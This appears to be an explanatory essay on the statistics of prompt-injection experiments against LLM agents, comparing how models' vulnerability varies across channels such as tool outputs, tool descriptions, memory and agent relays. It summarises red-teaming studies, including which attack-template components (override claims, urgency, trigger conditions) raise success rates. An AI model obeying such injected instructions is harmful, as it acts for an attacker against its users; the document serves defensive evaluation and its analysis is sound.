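A company choosing between GPT-4.1 and Gemini-3-Flash only needs to know how those two models behave, so statisticians would treat the model as a fixed effect. A researcher who claims that tool descriptions are more dangerous than tool outputs for language models in general is using the tested models as a sample, so they would treat the model as a random effect, even with the same data.

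With models as a random effect and channel as a fixed one, the score of an attempt is

score = overall mean + channel effect + *M* + *MC* + error.

*M* is the model's general vulnerability and *MC* is its particular response to the channel. Both vary around zero from model to model. The analyst estimates their variances, the variance components σ²(*M*) and σ²(*MC*), instead of a separate effect for each model.

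This changes the test for channel. If models respond differently to the channels, a different sample of models would give a different average channel effect, even with unlimited attempts on each model. The interaction therefore becomes part of the sampling error. With *n* attempts per cell in a balanced design, the mean squares have these expected values:

| Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|
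| Channel | σ²(error) + *n*σ²(*MC*) + a term for the true channel effect |
| Interaction | σ²(error) + *n*σ²(*MC*) |
| Residual | σ²(error) |

The channel and interaction rows differ only in the channel effect, so when the models are treated as a sample, the correct F for the channel effect is the channel mean square divided by the interaction mean square. The earlier tests divided by the residual mean square, so their results apply only to these models.

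In the four-model experiment, F for channel falls from 17.6 to 2.5 / 4.167 = 0.6. The change in success rate between channels varies so much across the four models that its average, 25 percentage points, has a standard error of 32 points. The variance component for the interaction is (4.167 − 0.142) / 20 = 0.20, with a square root of 0.45, so the interaction typically shifts a model's success rate on a channel by about 45 points.

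The main experiment shows the same reversal. With every model weighted equally, attacks through tool descriptions succeeded 3.1 percentage points less often than attacks through tool outputs. If attempts are independent and only these 13 models matter, the 95% interval for this difference runs from −5.3 to −0.9 points, and F is 7.9. If the models are a sample from a larger population, the interval runs from −19.5 to +13.3 points, and F is 0.2. The data therefore don't show which channel is more dangerous for models in general. This is a weaker conclusion than saying that the channel makes no difference on average, because the data are also compatible with a sizeable average difference in either direction.

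The 13 models are not a random sample, although the analysis calls them random. Five come from OpenAI and three from Mistral, and the researchers chose models that they could reach through one online service. Leong explicitly acknowledges this limit in the memory-attack experiment. Its nine models were chosen because they had proved vulnerable in an earlier screening, and six belong to the Qwen family, so Leong fits no hierarchical model (one that treats runs as grouped within models) and estimates no effect for a wider population. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 88.6% of 360 runs, with a published interval of 84.9% to 91.6%. If each model counts as one result, the attack worked on eight of nine, and the interval is 57% to 98%. Even that wider interval would apply only to models selected in the same way.

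### Resampling cells or models

Sakib and colleagues give two intervals for the same average that differ only in what counts as one observation. For each of the 52 combinations of model and setting, they take the higher of the two channels' attack success rates (the worst-channel rate) and subtract the rate through tool outputs. The average gain is 9.1 points. They calculate each interval with the bootstrap, drawing a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recalculating the average. They repeat this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

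| Unit drawn | Number of units | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Combination of model and setting | 52 | 4.4 to 14.3 points |
| Model | 13 | 1.6 to 21.1 points |

The interval for models is about twice as wide because each model's gains are so similar across the four settings. The correlation between these gains, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.9, which gives a design effect of 3.7. The 52 combinations therefore provide about as much information on the average model as 14 independent ones would.

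The interval is lopsided because two of the 13 models account for most of the total gain. GPT-5.4 gains 29.4 points and Gemini-3-Flash gains 65.8, while six models gain between 0.7 and 8.7 points and five gain nothing. The average gain is 4.4 points without Gemini and 2.1 without either model. The interval's lower limit is so low because about 11% of bootstrap samples of 13 models contain neither. In samples that contain Gemini several times, the average can exceed 20 points.

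The first version of the paper uses the narrower interval in its introduction and main results, and mentions the analysis by model only as a robustness check. The second version gives the interval from the analysis by model in the main text. That interval is better for statements about models beyond the 13, although it still treats models from one developer as unrelated. The worst-channel rate can't be lower than the rate through tool outputs, so neither interval could have included a negative gain, and an interval above zero is no evidence that the gain is real.

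### Crossed random effects in a logistic regression

A logistic mixed model combines logistic regression with random effects, and it can handle several kinds of grouping at once. For the 13-model study it might be

log-odds of success = baseline + channel + model + (model × channel) + injection task + user task + (model × injection task).

The baseline and the channel effect are fixed. Every other term is a random effect, whose values come from a normal distribution centred on zero with a variance that the software estimates. Model and injection task are crossed because every model is tested on every injection task. They would be nested if each model had its own injection tasks. The variance of the model × channel term measures how much the channel's effect differs between models on the log-odds scale.

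The regression in the second version of the paper treats the injection task as a fixed effect instead. This removes differences in average difficulty between the tasks, but attempts by one model on one injection task can still resemble one another. If a model follows injected instructions to send money unusually often and those to delete files unusually rarely, the regression treats each repetition of that pattern as independent evidence. The model × injection task term accounts for this pattern. A pattern that exists in only one channel would require a further term for the combination of model, channel and injection task.

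Random effects also pull extreme estimates towards the average, especially when a group has little data. No attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded through tool outputs, but the model still gets a finite estimate instead of causing separation. However, this relies on the effects being normally distributed. Eleven of the 13 models have modest gains or none, and a normal distribution fitted to those eleven would make a model like Gemini-3-Flash look almost impossible. Thirteen models are also too few to estimate a variance precisely, and two channels are far too few, so channel should stay a fixed effect.

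### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for educational tests, uses variance components to ask how well a score would hold up if the test conditions changed. The things being compared are the objects of measurement, here the models. The conditions that could have been different, such as the setting or the channel, are called facets. The generalizability coefficient is

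σ²(object) / (σ²(object) + σ²(error) / *k*),

where *k* is the number of conditions averaged, and the error is the variation in how the objects differ from one condition to the next. A coefficient of 1 means that new conditions would leave the differences between models unchanged, and 0 means that the average gives no information about them.

The published rates in the 13-model study allow two such calculations, with very different results. The first concerns channel preference, the difference between a model's success rates through the two channels, with the four AgentDojo settings as the conditions:

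| Settings tested | Coefficient for channel preference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.92 |

A team that has measured a model's channel preference in two settings would gain little from measuring it in two more. This agrees with what Sakib and colleagues observed, that a model's preferred channel in one setting usually predicts its preferred channel in the others.

The second calculation concerns general vulnerability, with the channels as the conditions. The estimated variance for models is slightly negative, which analysts treat as zero, so the coefficient is zero too. This is because the models' attack success rates through the two channels are almost uncorrelated (−0.12, or 0.26 without Gemini). Knowing how these models rank by vulnerability through tool outputs barely helps predict how they rank through tool descriptions. Two channels are too few to predict the ranking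 in a third, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the ranking to carry over.

### How small groups inflate a share

A factor with many levels can seem to explain a lot of variance by chance. If *N* scores are divided at random into *G* groups, the differences between groups will account for an average of

(*G* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

of the total variance. The first version of the paper attributes 34.4% of the variance to "model × injection task", its largest figure. With 35 injection tasks and 13 models there are 455 groups, so random grouping would produce 454 / 6829 = 6.6%. The 26 pairings of model and channel would get only 0.4%.

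In an extreme case, the analyst could form a group for every combination of model, user task and injection task, which would give 3,415 groups of two attempts each, one per channel. Those groups would explain 50% of the variance even if the results were random.

The groups in the real data explain some of the variance, so less is left for chance to explain. The omega squared correction lowers the 34.4% by 4.7 points, to 29.7%, and the 16.7% for pairings of model and channel by 0.3 points, to 16.4%. Small groups therefore don't account for the gap between the two figures.

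A bigger problem is that the 34.4% is a between-cell share, so like the 16.7%, it includes the main effects. Model and setting together explain about 15.5%, and every injection task belongs to one setting, so at most 18.9% is left for the interaction between model and injection task. Chance would account for about 4.5 points of that, and part of the rest comes from differences in average difficulty between injection tasks in the same setting. What remains is not clearly larger than the 10.1% for the interaction between model and channel. An analyst would need the success rate for each injection task to compare the two properly.

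### One attack text

The main experiment uses a single template for the attack text and changes only the attacker's goal. The text is identical in both channels, so differences in wording can't explain the results, but the experiment measures the channel effect only for this text. If another text worked better in tool outputs and worse in tool descriptions, channel and attack text would interact, and more attempts with the same text could not reveal that.

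There is some reason to suspect such an interaction, because the same wording may not suit tool descriptions and tool outputs equally well. The template presents the attacker's goal as something the agent must do before it uses the tool. That makes sense in a tool's description, which the agent reads before it calls anything, but the agent reads a tool's output only after the call. A template that presented the goal as a follow-up step might work better in tool outputs than in descriptions.

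Sakib and colleagues did vary the wording, but only in tool descriptions, and only on two models that are more vulnerable there than through tool outputs:

| Attack text in the tool description | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full template | 42.2% |
| Without the justification | 46.7% |
| Without the trigger condition | 51.7% |
| Without the urgency | 51.7% |
| Without the claim to override other instructions | 58.3% |
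| Attacker's instruction alone | 21.7% |

With 60 attempts per variant, the differences between the four texts that lack one component could be chance, but the drop to 21.7% probably isn't. The test shows that the attack doesn't depend on any single component. It can't show whether the difference between channels depends on the wording, because nobody ran the variants through tool outputs. Sakib and colleagues acknowledge this in the second version, and say that testing each attack text in each channel would be an important extension.

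The position of the text within the description may also matter. In a small test, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time with the text at the start, 50% in the middle and 83.3% at the end. The main experiment had the text at the end.

The effect of the user's request can also depend on the model. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 looked equally safe when Leong asked them to draft an email, each sending nothing to the attacker in 40 runs. In an exploratory follow-up, Leong supplied the content and asked the agents to send it. The attack then succeeded in 20 of 20 runs with GPT-5.4, 5 of 20 with GPT-5.6-sol and 6 of 20 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

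An experiment can test more attack texts without making more attempts. The four-model experiment ran one text five times in each scenario at temperature zero. With the same 160 attempts, it could have run five different texts once each through both channels.

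## What do other attack experiments show about models and channels?

Other experiments also find that a model's vulnerability depends on the channel, but the interaction usually explains a smaller share of the variance than it did for the 13 models. Researchers rarely publish a variance decomposition, so where a paper gives the success rate and number of runs for every combination of model and channel, the shares below are calculated from those figures.

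### One model at both 0% and 100%

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) tested five models on one kind of task, in which an agent summarises a document and emails the summary to a supervisor. The attacker wants another email sent to an outside address. The 764 runs were 428 attacks without a defence, 80 attacks with one, and 256 runs without an attack. The attack text arrived in the agent's stored memory, in a tool's output, or in a web page that one agent summarised for another. In a fourth scenario, the text told the agent to raise its own access privileges first.

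| Successes / attacks | Memory | Tool output | Relay between agents | Privilege request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 / 12 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 0 / 28 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0 / 24 | 8 / 8 | 8 / 8 | 1 / 28 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 36 | 0 / 36 | 3 / 20 | 1 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 20 |

The most striking case is DeepSeek, which would have looked as safe as the Claude models in a test that used only stored memory, but as unsafe as GPT-4o-mini in one that used only tool outputs.

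The table covers 412 of the 428 attacks without a defence. Its cells contain between 8 and 36 attacks, so the variance shares depend heavily on the weights:

| Share of variance in single runs | Model | Channel | Interaction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run counts equally | 29–37% | 7–14% | 46% | 10% |
| Every cell counts equally | 50% | 15% | 30% | 5% |
| Every cell counts equally, no privilege request | 76% | 5% | 16% | 4% |

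The ranges in the first row show the effect of entering model or channel first. The interaction is the largest term if every run counts equally, but the model is the largest if every cell counts equally. There is a good case for leaving out the privilege request, because Wang attributes its near-zero success rate to the design of the attack text and not to resistance in the models. That column therefore mixes a change of channel with a change of wording. Without it, the interaction falls to 16%, and DeepSeek accounts for 78% of what is left.

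The residual is very small for an attack experiment. All runs used the same type of task at temperature zero, so most cells contain only successes or only failures. DeepSeek's 24 failures through memory come from three batches spread over 17 days, which is some evidence that the result is stable over time, but not that it holds for other tasks.

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used a much more varied set of tasks, with 728 pairs of user task and attacker's goal based on AgentDojo. In one comparison, ten models received the attacker's goal either in a tool's output or at the end of the user's request. With 728 attempts for each of the 20 combinations of model and channel, the channel accounts for 22% of the variance, the interaction for 9% and the model for 7%.

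The large channel effect is unsurprising, since developers train models to do what users ask. Every model carried out the attacker's goal at least as often when it came from the user as when it came through tool outputs. But the size of the difference varied enough to change the models' order. Claude Opus 4.7 complied less often than Qwen3-235B through tool outputs (2.1% of attempts versus 41.9%) but more often when the goal was in the user's message (75.7% versus 47.0%). This reversal matters in practice only where an attacker can get text into the user's message.

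### Did the agent resist the attack or never see it?

An attack through a particular channel can fail because the model resists it or because the agent never reads it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, separated the two. The experiment put attack text in the output of the first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool in an agent's sequence, using 20 scenarios at each position. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

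| Position of the attack text | Attack succeeded | Agent read it and resisted | Agent never reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second tool | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Third tool | 2 | 5 | 13 |
| Fourth tool | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth tool | 0 | 1 | 19 |

The success rate falls from 60% at the first position to 20% at the second. Among the agents that read the text, it falls only from 67% (12 of 18) to 57% (4 of 7). Most of the drop therefore comes from agents that finished the task before seeing the attack. Each task needs only three tools, so an agent had little reason to reach the fourth or fifth position.

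Rashidi reports a Cramér's V of 0.58 for the effect of position. Cramér's V measures the association between two categorical variables on a scale from 0 to 1. When the outcome is yes or no, its square is the eta squared of a one-factor analysis, so position explains 34% of the variance. InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark of 1,054 injection cases, had already used Cramér's V to compare how closely success was associated with the user's case and with the attacker's case. Such a comparison measures each factor separately and has no interaction term.

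The same experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no successful attack at any position. If both models go into one analysis, the model accounts for 9.9% of the variance, the position for 15.1% and the interaction for another 15.1%. The last two figures are equal because no attack succeeded on one of the two models. The position can then affect only the other model's results, and analysis of variance divides that effect equally between the main effect and the interaction. The interaction therefore adds no information beyond the fact that one model never failed. The zero success rate doesn't prove resistance, because Claude Haiku sometimes answered without calling the tools that contained the attack.

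Wang tracked in more detail where attacks stop. Each attack text contained a unique code, and software recorded whether the code appeared in a tool's result, in a note written to shared memory, in the second agent's reading of that note, and in an outgoing action. In the relay between agents, the first agent always read the code. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek copied it into the note in all 8 of their runs, GPT-5-mini in 3 of 20, and the two Claude models in none of 40. Whenever the code reached the note, the attack succeeded.

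An attack's success rate is therefore the product of the rates at which it passes each stage. For GPT-5-mini this is 100% × 15% × 100% × 100% = 15%. Developers can use these rates to see at which stage they could intervene, which a variance share doesn't show.

The stage at which a model works can also affect how it should be used. In a pilot with PDF documents, Claude Haiku let no attack through when it wrote the note, but it carried out 2 of 3 attacks when it read a note written by GPT-4o-mini. Wang rightly treats this as a hypothesis because each cell had three runs.

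Defences may interact with channels too. Three defences and their combination left the attack success rate at 100% for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, through tool outputs and in the relay. Each cell had 8 runs. Wang explains that each defence covers a different point of entry. For example, a filter that checks what an agent writes to memory can't stop text that was in memory before the session began. This explanation doesn't fully fit the relay, where the attack passes through a memory write. Wang later states that the filter blocks attacks on every channel tested, which conflicts with the 100% success rates in the relay.

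### Splitting a paired difference

Sehwag and colleagues mainly tested whether agents become more vulnerable when they ask the user to clarify a request. They removed one necessary detail from each task, such as a recipient or a date, so that the agent had to ask for it, and they put the attack text in the reply. They compared this with the usual test, in which the request is complete and the attack is in a tool's output.

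Two things change at once in this comparison: the agent is now in the middle of a clarification, and the attack comes through a different channel. To separate them, Sehwag and colleagues added a condition in which the agent has asked for clarification but the attack still arrives in a tool's output. The total change in attack success rate is then

(tool output during clarification − tool output in normal use) + (reply − tool output, both during clarification).

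They call the first bracket the state effect and the second the channel effect. In the next table, the channel effect is the published total minus the published state effect.

| Change in percentage points | State effect | Channel effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | −4.6 | +50.9 | +46.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | +5.0 | +28.3 | +33.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | +12.0 | +12.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −16.1 | +26.3 | +10.2 |
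| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

The channel effect is positive for nine of the ten models, while the state effect varies in direction. Unlike variance shares, which are based on squared values, each model's differences keep their signs, so a reader can see that DeepSeek's two effects partly cancel. A model's differences also stay the same when researchers add or drop other models, whereas its contribution to an interaction changes.

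The comparison is paired by task because the models asked for clarification in only 54% to 81% of tasks. For Kimi K2.5, Sehwag and colleagues highlight a rise in success rate from 11.1% to 63.1%, or 52 points, but the first figure covers all 728 tasks and the second only those in which the model asked. On those tasks, the success rate in the usual test was already about 16.8%, so the paired increase is 46.3 points.

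Like Type I sums of squares, the split has the weakness of depending on the order of its steps. Only one order is possible here, because there is no reply to attack until the agent asks a question. The channel effect therefore applies only to agents in the middle of a clarification, and the split has no separate interaction term.

Sehwag and colleagues define the interaction of state and channel as the state effect for tool outputs minus the state effect for user messages. Calculated from their published figures, it is +19.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and −32.3 points for Qwen3-235B. Clarification made Claude less likely to obey an attack in a user message and made Qwen more likely to obey one, but it had a smaller effect on both models when the attack came through a tool output. The interaction of state and channel therefore differs between models, which makes it a three-way interaction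 of state, channel and model.

The wording of the attack may also contribute to the channel effect. A language model playing the user wrote each malicious reply to fit the agent's question and worked the attacker's goal into the answer. A tool's output can't be tailored to a question like this. Only the attacker's goal, not the exact text, seems to have been fixed across conditions, although Sehwag and colleagues describe the attack content as fixed.

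### When the model is the attacker

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) tests four models as attackers, giving each 100 runs against a deliberately insecure test server with three services. These services correspond to the channels in the other experiments.

| Runs that exploited the service | Web shop | Remote login | File server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 63% | 61% |
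| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44% | 42% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 92% | 92% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 83% | 98% |

The model accounts for 10.0% of the variance, the service for 1.5% and their interaction for 4.2%. Gemini did best on the web shop and remote login, but GPT-4o-mini did best on the file server. The differences between these two models on the web shop and the file server remain significant after Erdem's correction for 37 tests, so the reversal is probably not due to chance.

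It may still have little to do with skill at particular services. Each run contributes one result for every service, and the models attacked the services in different orders. Claude and Gemini began with the web shop, whereas Qwen began with the file server in 63% of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 82%. Qwen also declared the job finished too early in 52 runs, often after attacking only the file server. Its high success rate on the file server could simply reflect that it often started there. Giving each run a single service would remove the effect of attack order.

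Claude's results have a different problem because outages at its provider cut short 39 of its 100 runs, and the control software did not retry after this type of error. In all 58 runs without any such error, Claude exploited all three services. Setting its success rate to 100% on that basis moves Claude from third place to first and raises the model's share of the variance from 10% to 19%. The interaction's share rises only from 4.2% to 4.9%, because the outages lowered Claude's rates on all three services by similar amounts. Claude also ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the others at 0.3, so this comparison doesn't isolate the model either.

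### Interactions need large samples

Han (2026), in *The Envelope Layer*, held the channel fixed and varied what surrounded the message. An attacker's agent sent a malicious request to another agent, and the receiving software labeled the request. The weak label stated that the message came from another agent, and the strong label also warned the model not to trust it. In half the runs, the attacker added a line that made the message look as if it came from the user. Han crossed these two factors with three agent programs and five models, with 20 runs in each of the 60 cells, for a total of 1,200. The main outcome was whether the model failed to refuse, even if other safeguards later stopped the attack.

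According to Han, the smallest difference between two rates that can be detected reliably is about 43 percentage points with 20 runs per cell and about 19 with 100. Interactions are harder to detect because an interaction compares two differences, which makes its standard error about 1.4 times as large. With 20 runs in each of four cells, an interaction would have to be roughly 60 points to be detected reliably. Han therefore treats the single cells as descriptive and tests for interactions with a logistic regression on all 1,200 runs, using a likelihood-ratio test of the interaction terms together.

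In the regression, forgery weakened the strong label, with an interaction odds ratio of 2.10 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.98). Forgery raised the failure rate by 7.7 percentage points with a weak label and by 17.3 with a strong one. The interaction between forgery and label strength accounts for only 0.2% of the variance in single runs, compared with 29% for the model and 10% for the label.

That average also conceals large differences between the agent programs:

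| Increase in failures to refuse due to forgery | Weak label | Strong label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | +7 points | +39 points | +32 points |
| Hermes | −1 point | +18 points | +19 points |
| OpenClaw | +17 points | −5 points | −22 points |

The differences for Claude Code and OpenClaw are 54 points apart, about 4.3 standard errors if the runs are independent. These effects run in opposite directions, so a single odds ratio summarizes them poorly, and Han stresses that the effect of forgery depends on the program. The three programs differ in several ways, including their permission checks and how they store memory, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

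Han also ran the four conditions one after another instead of in random order, so changes over time could have affected the comparison. Such changes can be large. On OpenClaw without a label, 35% of attacks succeeded completely in an earlier study, and 73% did when Han measured again.

### A 50-point difference that is significant after all

An incomplete set of tests can hide real effects, just as small samples can. Rashidi also compared four styles of attack text on GPT-4o-mini, with 20 scenarios for each. The attack succeeded in 5 scenarios when the text was a neutral request, 12 when it claimed authority, and 15 when it assigned the agent a new role. Rashidi concludes that this range, from 25% to 75%, is not statistically significant.

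Rashidi reached this surprising conclusion by using Fisher's exact test to compare each style only with the version that claimed authority. The p-value is 0.054 for the neutral request, just above the usual threshold, and about 0.50 for the new role. Neither test compares 25% with 75%, a pair for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.004. Multiplying this by six, the number of possible pairs among four styles, corrects for choosing the pair with the largest difference and still gives 0.023.

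Fisher's test also doesn't account for all four styles using the same 20 scenarios. McNemar's test, which Sehwag and colleagues used for their paired comparisons, counts only the scenarios in which the two styles had different results. The totals don't give that number, but it must be between 10 and 20. The p-value is 0.002 if it is 10 and 0.041 if it is 20, so the difference is significant at the 5% level in either case, before any correction for several comparisons. Wording therefore seems to matter for this model.

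### How large is the interaction in different experiments?

The variance between cells is a better basis for comparing these experiments than the total variance, because the variety of tasks within a cell differs so much across experiments. The next table weights each combination of model and channel equally. For Han, it treats the four combinations of label and forgery as channels.

| Experiment | Models × channels | Cells' share of total variance | Interaction's share of cell differences |
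|---|---|---|---|
| Sakib and colleagues, four scenarios | 4 × 2 | 44% | 74% |
| Sakib and colleagues, AgentDojo | 13 × 2 | 16% | 54% |
| Rashidi, position of attack text | 2 × 5 | 40% | 38% |
| Wang, four scenarios | 5 × 4 | 95% | 32% |
| Erdem, models as attackers | 4 × 3 | 16% | 27% |
| Sehwag and colleagues, tool output or user message | 10 × 2 | 38% | 24% |
| Han, labels and forgery | 5 × 4 | 44% | 8% |

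Every experiment shows some interaction, but it accounts for more than half of the variation between cells only in those of Sakib and colleagues. Much of this difference between experiments comes from the choice of models and channels. Sehwag and colleagues included user messages, which most of their models obey far more often than tool outputs, and this enlarges the main effect of channel. Wang included two models that never failed and one that nearly always failed outside the privilege scenario, which enlarges the main effect of model. In the 13-model study, the average rates for the two channels happen to be close together, so the main effect of channel is small and the interaction makes up more of the remaining variation.

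None of the other experiments compares tool outputs with tool descriptions, so none directly replicates the 13-model result. Together they make it likely that models respond differently to different channels, but they don't provide a typical interaction size that an evaluator could assume for a new set of models.

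## How should a security evaluator read the shares?

A variance share describes one experiment. It depends on which models, channels and tasks the researchers chose, as well as on how the models behave. An evaluator who has to choose a model, close off a channel or pay for a defence needs other figures, but can calculate most of them from the same data.

### Shares change with the models, channels and tasks

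The next table shows the shares for the 13-model study, recalculated without one or both of the models that become much more vulnerable when the attack moves to tool descriptions. Each figure is a share of the variance between success rates, with every model and AgentDojo setting weighted equally.

| Models included | Model | Channel | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 43.1% | 2.5% | 54.4% |
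| Without Gemini-3-Flash | 55.5% | 12.2% | 32.3% |
| Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 23.4% | 23.2% |

Leaving out Gemini and GPT-5.4 multiplies the channel's share of the variance by nine and cuts the interaction's share by more than half, although attack success rates against the other 11 models stay the same. Most of those 11 are more vulnerable through tool outputs. The two excluded models differ so much in the opposite direction that including them cancels most of the average difference between channels.

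The choice of channels matters just as much. In the four-model experiment, the model accounts for 4.7% of the variance in single attempts across both channels. Its share would have been 58% if the tester had used only tool outputs, and 17% with only tool descriptions.

The channel's share of the variance also varies by task. Averaged over the 13 models, attacks in Slack succeeded 58% of the time through outputs and 36% through descriptions, and the channel accounted for 5.1% of the variance. In the office workspace, descriptions were more dangerous, with a success rate of 14% against 10% for outputs, and the channel accounted for 0.4%.

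### Lewontin's argument that variance is not cause

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that this dependence makes variance shares useless as measures of cause. His target was heritability, the share of the variation in a trait attributed to genes. The psychologist Arthur Jensen and others had treated the high heritability of IQ as evidence about how much schooling could achieve. Lewontin replied that a simple change in the environment can completely alter even a trait with a heritability of 100%, which is why inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated. Similarly, even if the model explained all the variance in an attack experiment, a new defence could still bring every model's success rate to zero.

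Lewontin argued that when causes interact, nobody can divide a single result between them. If two men lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks tells us nothing about who contributed more. Analysts avoid this problem by dividing up the deviations from an average instead. But the average depends on which genes and environments are common in the population, so the result describes only that population.

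The variance can rise when a factor stops varying, so the factor's share is not the amount by which the variance would fall, although it is commonly misread that way. Lewontin showed that this can happen if the genotype or environment that remains is one in which the other factor has a larger effect. With yes-or-no outcomes, it can happen even without an interaction. Suppose attacks succeed 50% of the time on model A and 10% on model B, whatever the channel. The overall rate is 30%, the variance is 0.21, and the model accounts for 19% of it. If everyone switched to model A, the variance would rise to 0.25.

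Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction, a table or curve that gives the trait for each combination of genotype and environment. He redrew survival data for fruit-fly larvae of many genotypes, raised at three temperatures, and the curves crossed repeatedly. He allowed one exception to his argument, when the effects of genes and environment simply add up. Differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment, and an analysis of variance can estimate them. Otherwise, he recommended that geneticists "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

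### What a controlled experiment can show

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to attack experiments. Human geneticists can't put the same genotype into several environments, but an evaluator can attack the same model through every channel with identical text. The table of success rates by model and channel therefore gives each model's norm of reaction. If only the channel differs between two cells for the same model, the difference in success rate is the causal effect of moving the attack from one channel to the other, for that model and those tasks.

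In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) defines the strength of a cause as the outcome with the cause minus the outcome with a stated alternative, under the same background conditions. Measuring this often takes only two cells of the table that an analysis of variance would use. A cause has no single strength under this definition, because the difference depends on the alternative.

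Northcott illustrates this with invented plant heights. Three fertilisers produce average heights of 80, 50 and 20, while three breeds produce 55, 50 and 45, so the sum of squares for fertiliser is 36 times that for breed. Suppose a farmer uses all the fertilisers and breeds equally and can make one change. He can raise the share of plants that get the best fertiliser from a third to 40%, which adds 3 units to the average height, or he can plant only the best breed, which adds 5. He should change the breed, even though fertiliser explains nearly all the variance.

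A security team might be able to replace the model or stop outsiders from editing tool descriptions, and it needs to know how many attacks each option would prevent. A variance share doesn't measure that. Northcott also points out that analysis of variance concerns the spread of outcomes, while people usually care about their level. An evaluator wants attacks to fail and cares little whether they fail equally often on every model.

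Bourrat defends a narrower causal reading in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*. In the standard model, heritability measures how much eliminating genetic differences would change a population's variance. But analysis of variance estimates it incorrectly when genes and environment interact, and interactions keep appearing in these attack experiments.

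Comparisons between models need more care than comparisons between channels. Moving an attack to a different channel changes one thing, whereas replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changes the training data, safety training, model size and much else. The difference in success rates is a sound estimate of the effect of switching models under the test conditions, but it doesn't identify which of these features is responsible.

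### A channel share of zero

The channel matters even though the first version of the paper by Sakib and colleagues attributes 0.0% of the variance to it. Moving the attack from one channel to another changes the success rate by an average of 21 points, counting increases and decreases alike, and by more than 10 points for eight of the 13 models.

A short calculation shows where those changes go. In a balanced design with two channels, let *d* be the change in a model's success rate when the attack moves from one channel to the other. Then

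variance due to channel = (mean of *d*)² / 4,

variance due to interaction = (variance of *d*) / 4,

and the two add up to the mean of *d*² divided by 4. The channel's share depends only on the average change, so it can be zero even if every model changes by 60 points, as in the invented crossover table. To find out how much the channel matters to individual models, a reader should add the channel's share to the interaction's.

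The sum can be converted back into percentage points. If the overall success rate is *p*, the typical change (the square root of the mean of *d*²) is

2√((channel share + interaction share) × *p*(1 − *p*)).

For the 13 models, shares of 0.03% and 10.1% and an overall success rate of 31% give a typical change of 29 points. A change that large would matter to almost anyone deploying an agent, even though an interaction of 10% sounds modest. The typical change is higher than the average of 21 points because squaring gives more weight to large changes such as Gemini's.

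### How often do models change places?

Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) change order between the channels. Sakib and colleagues resampled the test cases and give an interval of 39.7% to 52.6%. If the two rankings were unrelated, about half of the pairs would reverse.

In 18 of the 35 reversals, the two models differ by at least 10 points in both channels. Gemini accounts for 10 of those 18, and it changes order with 11 of the 12 other models overall. Other reversals depend on small differences. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small, for example, differ by only 0.2 points through tool outputs, so a few different results could have changed their order. Among the 11 models other than Gemini and GPT-5.4, 19 of 55 pairs (35%) reverse, so a ranking of those models by tool outputs only weakly predicts their ranking by tool descriptions.

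Testing only one channel can lead a team to choose a vulnerable model. Attacks through tool outputs succeed least often against GPT-5.4 (0%) and Gemini (8.8%), so a team that tested only this channel and couldn't use GPT-5.4 would choose Gemini. But attacks through tool descriptions succeed against Gemini 74.6% of the time, the highest rate among the 13 models.

### When the attacker picks the channel

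An average over channels describes an attacker who chooses between them at random. A capable attacker would use whichever works better, so Sakib and colleagues propose reporting the worst-channel rate. It averages 46.5% over the 52 combinations of model and setting, compared with 37.5% for tool outputs alone and 31.5% for tool descriptions alone.

The attack success rate is on average 9.1 points higher through descriptions than through tool outputs, but most of that gain comes from Gemini and GPT-5.4, and the median gain is only 1.4 points. The median model is GPT-4o, and its gain comes entirely from the travel setting, where 18 of 35 attacks succeeded through descriptions and 16 of 35 through outputs. The first version of the paper sensibly reports the weaknesses of Gemini and GPT-5.4 as separate findings.

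The worst-channel rate is relevant only if the attacker can reach every channel it covers. Someone who can email an agent's user can put text into a tool's output, but usually can't edit the email tool's description. The developer of a third-party tool may control both. An evaluator should therefore take the maximum over the channels a particular attacker can use, which may give a different rate for each kind of attacker.

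Taking the maximum also introduces a bias. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% through both channels and each gets 45 independent attempts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 7.3 points, so one of them will usually come out too high, and the maximum selects it. The average bias is approximately

*s*√((1 − ρ) / π),

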